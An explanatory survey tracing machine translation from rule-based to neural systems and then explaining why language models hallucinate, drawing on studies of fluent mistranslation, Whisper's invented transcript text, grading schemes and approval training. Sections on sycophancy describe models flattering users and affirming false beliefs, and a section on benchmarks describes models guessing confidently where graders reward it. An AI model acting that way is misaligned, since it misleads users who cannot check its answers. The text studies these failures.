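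Some rule-based programs could also detect their own failures. From 1977, a Canadian program called Météo translated weather bulletins from English into French and passed sentences that its rules did not cover to human translators. This was practical because the bulletins use a small vocabulary and repeat the same constructions.

Progress on general text was much slower than Dostert had predicted. The American agencies that paid for the research asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) for a review. In its 1966 report, the committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no prospect of useful results soon.

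ALPAC's own test measured two kinds of quality. Readers rated how intelligible each translated sentence was. They then read the original, or a careful human translation of it, and rated how much it added to what the machine translation had told them. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the committee called these qualities intelligibility and fidelity, and that American evaluations in the 1990s called them fluency and adequacy.

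### From phrases to neural networks

In the 1990s researchers began to replace the rules with statistics. Phrase-based systems, the leading kind from the early 2000s until about 2015, learned from millions of sentences that people had already translated. They recorded how often each short run of words corresponded to a particular run of words in the other language. To translate a new sentence, a system divided it into such pieces and searched for the combination with the highest score, which was roughly:

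score = phrase probabilities × fluency of the result × penalty for changing the word order

Each piece contained only neighbouring words, but in the example five words separate *setzte* from *ab*. A phrase-based system might therefore produce "The doctor put the drug on Monday not from". Each piece of this output is a plausible translation of a few German words, but together they make no sense. "Not" remains because the system had to cover every part of the source sentence.

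A neural system converts the source sentence into lists of numbers and produces the translation one word at a time. It calculates the probability of a complete translation by multiplying:

P(translation) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

Every factor also depends on the source sentence, and the attention mechanism lets the network draw on different source words at each step, but nothing forces it to use them all. Multiplying the probabilities also favours short translations. If every word had a probability of 0.8, the nine words of "The doctor did not stop the medication on Monday" would score 0.13, while the seven words of "The doctor stopped the medication on Monday" would score 0.21. The shorter sentence is fluent English but means the opposite of the original. Developers adjust the scores for length, but the adjustment is imperfect.

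Companies adopted neural translation quickly because it scored better overall. In the 2016 news translation task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly competition, neural systems significantly outperformed phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions where both competed. The same year, SYSTRAN, which already sold rule-based and statistical translation, released neural systems for 32 language pairs.

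SYSTRAN's engineers kept some hand-built components, including one that replaced numbers with a placeholder and restored them afterwards. This needed care, as Crego, Kim and colleagues explain in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), because Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so "25 billion" becomes 250 of these units. A system that learned to replace "billion" with the Korean unit and copied the number unchanged would turn 1.4 billion into 140 million, and the result would look normal.

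### Counting errors in English-to-Croatian translation

The most useful early comparison of the two methods is *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017). It compares three English-to-Croatian systems built from the same 4.8 million sentence pairs. The first was an ordinary phrase-based system. The second added grammatical information to a phrase-based system, because Croatian has many word endings that English lacks. The third was a neural system with attention, using a design that predates the transformer.

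Each system translated the same 100 sentences, chosen at random from a set of news articles. Two annotators trained in linguistics marked every error they found. They could see the English original, a professional translation and all three machine translations. The table shows how many words they marked for each kind of error, with the two annotators' counts added together.

| Error | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with grammar | Neural |
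|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency, all types** | **641** | **518** | **188** |
| Agreement, such as gender or case | 370 | 276 | 102 |
| Word order | 84 | 64 | 22 |
| Unintelligible | 46 | 47 | 0 |
| **Accuracy, all types** | **369** | **291** | **266** |
| Mistranslation | 289 | 230 | 197 |
| Omission | 35 | 23 | 49 |
| Left untranslated | 23 | 19 | 6 |
| **Total** | **1,010** | **809** | **469** |

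The two neural subtotals add up to 454, not the printed 469. The study's count of words without a fluency error suggests that 188 should be 203, which would bring the sum to 469.

The neural system made less than half as many errors as the ordinary phrase-based system, and fewer of almost every type. Fluency errors fell by about 70%, but accuracy errors fell by only 28%. As a result, the share of errors that were accuracy errors rose from about 37% to nearly 60%, whichever fluency figure is right.

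But accuracy errors became less common, falling from 96 to 73 per thousand words. Omissions were the exception, rising from 9 to 13. The increase over the phrase-based system with added grammar was statistically significant, and Klubička and colleagues suggest that the neural system tended to sacrifice completeness for fluency. A reader who sees only the Croatian text is unlikely to notice an omission.

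An accuracy error is also harder to notice when the words around it are correct. The phrase-based system's mistranslations often appeared in sentences with wrong word endings and jumbled order, which gave readers a reason to distrust the whole sentence. The neural system removed most of those signs.

The annotators also agreed less about the neural translations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Klubička and colleagues measured 0.56 for the ordinary phrase-based system, 0.49 for the one with added grammar and 0.44 for the neural system. This drop is weak evidence that the neural system's errors were harder to detect. Agreement on word order fell from 0.56 to 0.21, but agreement on mistranslations rose from 0.51 to 0.58. The measure also tends to fall when errors become rare, since a few disagreements then count for more. The evidence is weaker still for ordinary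 readers, because most of them don't have the original text, as the annotators did.

In *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality*, Elbayad, Ustaszewski and colleagues (2020) did a similar count for a transformer, using 200 sentences in each direction between German and English. Accuracy errors made up 81% of the total when the system translated into English (716 versus 173 fluency errors) and 66% into German (519 versus 272). A neural network that was not a transformer had similar proportions, so the pattern is not specific to transformers.

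Transformers still made some obvious mistakes. They build rare words from fragments, so *Pfadfinder*, a German word for "scout", could become *Badfinder*, which is not a word. An error analysis by Van Brussel and colleagues (2018), cited by Elbayad and colleagues, concluded that omissions and mistranslations by neural systems are particularly hard for users to spot and correct, because the translation often still reads fluently.

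### Text unlike the training data

The Croatian test used news articles, which the systems handled fairly well. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested systems on unfamiliar subjects. They trained phrase-based and neural systems to translate German into English using five separate collections of text: laws, medical documents, computer manuals and software text, the Koran, and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five.

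They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts the short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. The medical systems did reasonably well on medical text, with 43.5 for the phrase-based system and 39.4 for the neural one. On legal text these scores fell to 10.2 and 3.9. Both are very poor, but the two kinds of system failed differently, as their translations of a subtitle meaning "Look around you" (*Schaue um dich herum*) show:

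| Training text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Medical | Schaue by dich around. | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 |
| Computing | To Schaue by itself. | Switches to paused. |
| Koran | And you see. | Take heed of your own souls. |
| Law | In order to implement dich Schaue. | Sughum gravecorn. |

Phrase-based systems usually left unfamiliar words in German, so readers could see that something had gone wrong. Neural systems more often produced good English unrelated to the source, which researchers call hallucination. There were exceptions, since the neural output "Sughum gravecorn" would mislead nobody and the phrase-based output "And you see" might mislead a reader.

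The same difference appeared with single words. Neither system had seen *einkesselte*, which means "closed in on", during training. The phrase-based system wrote "police einkesselte him", and the neural system wrote "police stabbed him". Koehn and Knowles describe the neural system as failing "silently". Its mistakes were more dangerous, but it translated more of the unseen words correctly, 60.1% compared with 53.2%.

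Neural translation also left out more words. In a comparison of two systems with the same BLEU score, Koehn and Knowles estimated that the neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words, or 5.9%, while the phrase-based system dropped 2,274, or 3.5%. In another test on very long sentences, the neural translations were only about 86% as long as the human ones.

Too little training data could have the same effect as the wrong kind. A neural system trained on about 377,000 words of English and Spanish translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into Spanish text about a coordinating body and self-determination. When trained on 1,024 times as much text, the neural system scored higher than the phrase-based system it was compared with.

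These experiments also predate the transformer. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) repeated the comparison with a transformer trained on medical text. The transformer's average score on the other four subjects was 11.7, now almost the same as the phrase-based system's 11.8.

A person then judged 100 sentences per subject without knowing which system had produced them. The judge rated fluency from the translation alone and adequacy by comparing the translation with the German. Translations counted as hallucinations if they were inadequate but at least partly fluent.

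| | Medical text | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2% | 35% |
| Phrase-based system | 1% | 4% |
| Human translation | 2% | 2% |

A sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" was translated as a statement that kidney disease does not significantly affect certain drug measurements. Müller and colleagues explain that a neural translator is in effect a language model that also uses the source sentence. If the source is too unfamiliar, the network may make little use of it and produce a sentence typical of its training text. Training the transformer so that the original could be reconstructed from its translations reduced hallucinations only from 35% to 29%.

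This is good evidence that plausible output makes errors harder to notice. Both systems had the same training text, the same test sentences and nearly the same average score, so a harder task cannot explain the difference. Rarer errors cannot explain it either, because on unfamiliar subjects 84% of the transformer's translations were inadequate, compared with 57% of the phrase-based system's. Opacity may have made the failures harder for engineers to repair, but an explanation of how either system worked would not have helped a reader notice them.

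This evidence is limited because one of the researchers did all the judging, and few people would use a system trained only on medical documents to translate film dialogue. On medical text, both systems had about the same rate as human translations.

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, tested 36 systems in a more ordinary situation, translating talks from six languages into English. Half the systems were phrase-based and half were neural. A program labelled a translation fluently inadequate if its word sequences resembled normal English but its content differed greatly from that of a human translation. Even the worst system, a neural one for Chinese, produced such translations less than 2% of the time. The rate was consistently higher for neural systems than for phrase-based ones, and it fell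 when developers trained the systems further on talks.

Martindale and colleagues thought their program probably overestimated the problem, because it accepted too many sentences as fluent. But they set its threshold for inadequacy using pairs of unrelated sentences, so it caught only extreme errors. A translation that dropped "not" but was otherwise correct would probably have passed as adequate. The 2% figure therefore estimates how often a system lost almost all of the meaning, rather than how often it misled readers.

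### What readers notice

Fluent errors are a problem only if readers believe them. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The officers did not ask an Arabic speaker to check the translation first.

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) ran a pilot study of how such errors affect trust. They showed 89 people five translated news passages, supposedly all from one system. Everyone saw the same three good translations first. Depending on the group, the fourth was good, badly written, or fluent but wrong in meaning. The fifth was good again. Participants rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each passage.

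Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 among people who saw the badly written translation, but recovered after the next good one. They could recognise that error from the English alone. The misleading translation, which gave false information, had no significant effect on trust compared with a good one, even though participants had by then seen what the passage should have said.

The study had only about 30 people in each group, and it used only one example of each kind of error, so the result may be due to the particular passages. Martindale and Carpuat checked that participants understood the misleading translation, but not that they understood the correction. Participants also had nothing to lose by trusting a bad translation. The result fits the idea that readers use fluency as a guide to accuracy, but it does not show how strong the effect is in practice.

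In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) tested this idea on a larger scale by asking 63 professional translators to judge neural translations from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators first read only the English and rated its fluency and how likely it was to match the original's meaning. About 93% of the translations rated fluent were also believable, compared with 10% of the others.

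Only about a fifth to a quarter of the inadequate translations, however, were believable enough that they could have misled someone. Readers could recognize some of the others as errors from their content, such as "the only natural thing is that my son is the vending machine". But the researchers had deliberately chosen systems that made many mistakes. A better system would produce fewer absurd sentences, so a larger share of its remaining errors might be believable.

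### A similar change in speech recognition

Older speech recognition programs matched sounds to a dictionary of pronunciations and used statistics about word sequences to choose between the candidates. Their typical mistakes were words that sounded like the right ones, such as "wreck a nice beach" for "recognise speech". Someone who read the transcript aloud could often work out what the speaker had said.

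Whisper, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2022, generates a transcript piece by piece, much as a neural translator generates a translation. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested it on 13,140 short recordings for their paper *Careless Whisper* (2024). In 187 of them, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these additions were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence. In one case, Whisper added a knife and several killings to a remark about a boy and an umbrella.

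The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia, a disorder that affects speech, and 1.2% for other speakers. Recordings with long pauses were especially prone to the problem. Other companies' speech recognition systems did not invent comparable text in the researchers' tests, so the fault is not inevitable in modern speech recognition. The tests took place in 2023, and later versions of Whisper may behave differently. Invented sentences look no different from real ones in a transcript, so someone has to check it against the recording, just as a translation has to be checked against its source.

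### Translation by language models

Large language models can translate even though developers do not build them specifically for it, and they have generally continued the improvement in quality. Flamich and colleagues describe the best current systems as close or equal to human translators. The organisers of WMT have had to make their tests harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, including language models, on more difficult texts than before. Because the tests have changed, scores from different years do not measure the improvement directly.

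The remaining errors are mostly errors of meaning. *LQM* (2026) analysed translations by six language models between English and seven Arabic dialects. Accuracy errors made up at least 77% of the roughly 6,100 errors marked, including mistranslations (60.1%), additions (7.4%) and missing content (5.8%). Grammar accounted for only 5.3%, and annotators marked just five passages as inconsistent or unintelligible.

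This share is about twice that of the phrase-based system in the Croatian study. The two studies used different languages and categories, so the figures do not show how much of the difference comes from the models. *LQM* also warns that annotators often used "mistranslation" for problems that fit no other category. The near absence of unintelligible text is stronger evidence, since Arabic dialects are a difficult test.

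Training a model to write more readable text can also make meaning errors more common. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026) describes a model trained this way to translate emergency information. Annotators found 213 errors in its translations, compared with 56 in those from the version without readability training. The most common errors were undertranslations (74), where the wording is less specific than the original, and omissions (43). Evaluators still judged most of the more readable translations acceptable.

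In the constructed example, a model of this kind might write "The doctor continued the treatment". This is good English and nearly right, but it omits Monday and the fact that the treatment was a drug. Some readers would find it the better translation, but someone who needed to know which treatment continued, and when, could not tell that the original contained more. *Translating Under Pressure* cautions that its strict error categories penalise any departure from literal translation, so a high error count does not necessarily mean users would be dissatisfied.

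Flamich and colleagues argue that some conflict between accuracy and naturalness is unavoidable. They define naturalness as how closely a system's output as a whole resembles ordinary writing in the target language, and prove that as the required level of naturalness increases, the best achievable accuracy never rises and almost always falls. For example, the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* means that the speaker's teacher is nice and that she is a woman. "My teacher is nice" omits her gender, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd.

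The conflict matters only for systems already near the limit. An early system could improve in accuracy and naturalness at once, as the neural system in the Croatian study did. For the best current systems, Flamich and colleagues expect a gain in one to mean a loss in the other. A loss of accuracy is easier to miss, because a reader can notice unnatural wording but not missing information.

These losses are also hard to measure, because automatic scores can be misleading. Flamich and colleagues point out that at WMT in 2024, the systems with the best automatic scores did not receive the best human ratings. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) calls human evaluation "indispensable".

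Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, found one reason in COMET, a widely used program that scores a machine translation using the original text and a human translation. When they tested good German-to-English translations and replaced the German original with an unrelated sentence, the average score fell only from 0.89 to 0.85. When they replaced the human translation instead, it fell to 0.43. COMET's scores depended mostly on how closely the two English translations resembled each other, so it could miss an error that appeared in both.

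## Language models and plausible falsehoods, 2018 to 2026

Large language models brought the fluent errors of neural translation to questions on almost any subject. A reader who doubts a translation can ask someone to compare it with the original, but a person who asks a language model for a fact usually has no such text to check the answer against, and the model may have had none to draw on either.

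### How a transformer produces text

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers called a vector. It makes some odd mistakes because it works with these vectors instead of letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". A model may receive this word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model that writes out its reasoning before answering spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

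Attention then lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. The network uses learned weights to calculate three new vectors for every token, called its query, key and value, and combines them as follows:

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. The network compares a token's query with every key by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It divides these scores by √*d* and applies softmax, as image classifiers do, to turn them into percentages. The result is an average of the values, weighted by those percentages.

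Suppose the text is "Australia's capital is", each word is one token, and the query for "is" is (1, 1, 1, 1). With invented keys and values, the calculation is:

| Token | Key | Score | Score / √4 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 67% | (1, 0) |
| capital | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 24% | (0, 1) |
| is | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9% | (0, 0) |

The weighted average is (0.67, 0.24). If the first number stands for Australia and the second for capital cities, the vector for "is" now contains information about both. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, which rarely have such clear meanings. The network repeats this process over many layers. In a language model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because the model is trained to predict what comes next.

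From the last token's vector, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small model might give "Canberra" 70%, "Sydney" 25% and "Melbourne" 5%. The system then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, so this model would name Sydney a quarter of the time. The system adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Lowering the temperature, the number *T* that divides the scores before softmax, makes the choice less random. At *T* = 0.5, the chance of "Sydney" falls to 11%.

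Choosing the most probable token would give "Canberra" every time, but this doesn't help if the model has no information about the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of its authors, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

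### Why wrong answers resemble right ones

During training, a language model receives the same kind of penalty as an image classifier, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Almost any text can serve as training data, because the text supplies the correct next token. But the penalty depends on what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true.

During training, a language model may have to predict the date that follows "was born on" when it has no information about which date is correct. If it gives all 365 dates the same probability, the penalty is ln(365), or about 5.9. If it puts 90% on a phrase such as "an unknown date" and divides the other 10% equally among the dates, the penalty rises to about 8.2. Writers nearly always follow these words with a date, so training pushes the model to do the same, and it produces a sentence that has the same form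 as a true one but gives the wrong date.

### Why developers built larger models

Most earlier neural language models processed text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips and makes much larger models practical. OpenAI's first GPT model had about 117 million weights in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

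Many of the early models' errors were easy to see. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said the model's typical failures included repetitive text, sudden changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's loss, its average penalty per token, falls predictably as the model grows. With enough training text and computing power, the loss is roughly proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of weights. Ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 0.84, and a hundred times as many by 0.70. The pattern held over such a wide range of sizes that a company could estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. Expert systems had not improved this predictably with size, because each new rule made the next one harder to add.

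GPT-3 showed that a lower loss also brought useful abilities. Given a few sample questions and answers in its input, the largest version answered about 71% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with about 7% for the smallest. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for trivia, and the same model could translate, summarise and write simple programs. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. DeepMind's model with 70 billion weights outperformed one with 280 billion because it was trained on far more text.

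A model with a lower loss better predicts what people write, including their false statements. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, apparently because they were better at reproducing the misconceptions. Later training stages reduced this kind of error.

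### Why error-free training data would not be enough

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argued that a model would produce errors such as invented birthdays even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the argument in a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument starts by connecting writing with classification.

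Imagine a program that sorts statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements it receives are true, and the rest are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this job if it labels a statement valid whenever the statement's probability exceeds a threshold, which the proof sets at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

share of output that is wrong ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

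The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

For a person whose birthday is missing from the training data, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error and misclassifies only the true statement. Since true statements make up half of the test, its classification error rate is 50%. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0, and at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's answers must be wrong. This matches the error rate of a model that picks one of 365 dates at random.

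Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such cases are from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They use Alan Turing's idea that, in a large sample, the share of observations that occur only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of later questions will concern birthdays the data do not contain. A model that has completed only its first stage of training should therefore give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because they appear so often in the data. According to Kalai and colleagues, an experimental study by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the relationship.

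Invented references to books and articles fit this account less well, because most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from using a model poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" are another example.

The proof does not show that false answers are inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. However, the first stage of training selects against such a program because it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

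### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train language models further after this first stage, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several of these later training methods reduce false answers. They argue that the rest persist partly because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer scores 0, guessing scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points on average. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy, however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, so abstaining is better.

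If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could rate an abstention below an answer that contained false statements.

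They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions normally, then again with a note that only right answers would earn credit.

| Model | Question | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | With note | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
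| GPT-5-mini | With note | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini would rank above the newer GPT-5-mini by accuracy, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and gave nearly as many wrong answers as o4-mini. Its knowledge of these facts was therefore only slightly better, and its much lower error rate on the ordinary questions came from declining to answer more of them.

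Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way to reduce errors. They had four leading models answer each question twice and check whether the answers agreed. If the answers differed, the system gave no answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
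| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced wrong answers by between a third and two thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks state the penalty for errors in each question. When they did this, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the system picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

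### How much do the incentives explain?

The argument about grading has less support than the proof about the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues showed that common tests reward guessing, but they did not train one model under each scoring system and compare the results. The developers of the four models also faced the same leaderboards, yet Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the ordinary questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro left about 1%. Developers evidently have some freedom to make a model abstain more.

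A penalty also works only if the system can estimate its own chance of being right. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by answering none of the questions. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Changing the grading would give developers a reason to fix this overconfidence but not a method for doing so.

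Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. The paper's three categories of right, wrong and no answer also leave out hedged replies such as "probably 1912, but check". Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that users accustomed to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often said it did not know. If so, developers would have a stronger incentive from the market to keep chatbots sounding confident than from better benchmarks to have them admit uncertainty.

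### What training on human approval changed

From 2022, developers widely used people's judgements to turn text predictors into assistants. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network rates highly.

Training models to give answers that people approved of made them more useful and reduced some errors. OpenAI reported in 2022 that a model trained this way invented information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

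But approval training made the models' probabilities less reliable. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.7% before approval training and 7.4% after it, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. Before approval training, the loss rewards a model for giving each answer a probability that matches how often that answer is right. Approval training instead rewards the answers people prefer, so a preferred answer can receive more probability than the evidence supports.

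The damage to calibration may be partly superficial. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored the calibration of one of their approval-trained models. The same method, temperature scaling, had repaired the calibration of image classifiers. However, chatbot users normally see only the words of the answer, so a well-calibrated probability inside the system helps them only if the wording reflects it.

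Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to affirm the user's stated beliefs, right or wrong. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, explains that treating the user as right can make a model appear more helpful. It cites an experiment in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly flattering, and said the company had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

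### Models trained to be warm

Training a model to sound friendly can have a similar effect, even without human ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies.

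The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four of the main tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

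The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

To check whether any additional training would have increased errors as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process alone could not explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm replies were somewhat shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

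The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the problem. The smallest model was the exception, losing 8.6 points on general knowledge.

The study is good evidence that changing a model's style can change its accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of training on human approval, because it did not use that kind of training. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded most refusals from their analysis, so the results do not show whether warm models abstain less. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, which might avoid the conflict between warmth and accuracy or make it worse.

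### When a model answers and when it declines

Developers also train models to decline questions they cannot answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers investigated how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They identified patterns of activity, called features, that tend to occur with a recognisable idea, such as a familiar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

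Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer questions by default. A question activated features linked to being unable to answer, unless something suppressed them. When the question was which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppressed them, and the model answered "basketball". Michael Batkin, a name the researchers invented, did not activate the familiar-name features, so the model replied that it did not know. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

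The same mechanism can fail even when researchers do not interfere with it. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named the 2012 AlexNet paper, which he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model did not have the right answer. Weakening the "known answer" features made the model more likely to decline to answer.

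A system that tests whether a name is familiar will usually decline questions about people whose names it doesn't recognize, but it can give false answers when asked for obscure facts about someone famous. This would explain why some false answers concern well-known people.

These experiments are stronger evidence than observing the model's answers, because the researchers changed the features and the answers changed as predicted. But they covered one model, which Anthropic has since replaced, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Finding such a mechanism takes specialists hours, so users still cannot see how the models produce their answers.

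### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience that November with about 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so scores run from −100 to 100.

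The table applies this calculation to results that Artificial Analysis published for the first version of the test, and lists the models in order of release. The last column includes partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
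| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Google's newer model gave just over half as many wrong answers as its predecessor, almost entirely because it abstained more often. It gave no more right answers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 abstained slightly less often than Fable 5 and gave slightly more right answers, with about as many errors.

According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at the setting where GPT-5.5 had scored 20. No setting of Astra ranked among the three most accurate results, the lowest of which was 65%, so Astra gave wrong answers to at most about 22% of the questions and left at least 13% without a full answer. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% and left 6% without a full answer. Astra therefore made fewer errors, but these figures do not show whether it also answered more questions correctly.

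Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. Its hallucination rate, which the benchmark defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not right, is 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and leaves 37% without a full answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but answers 22% of the questions wrongly.

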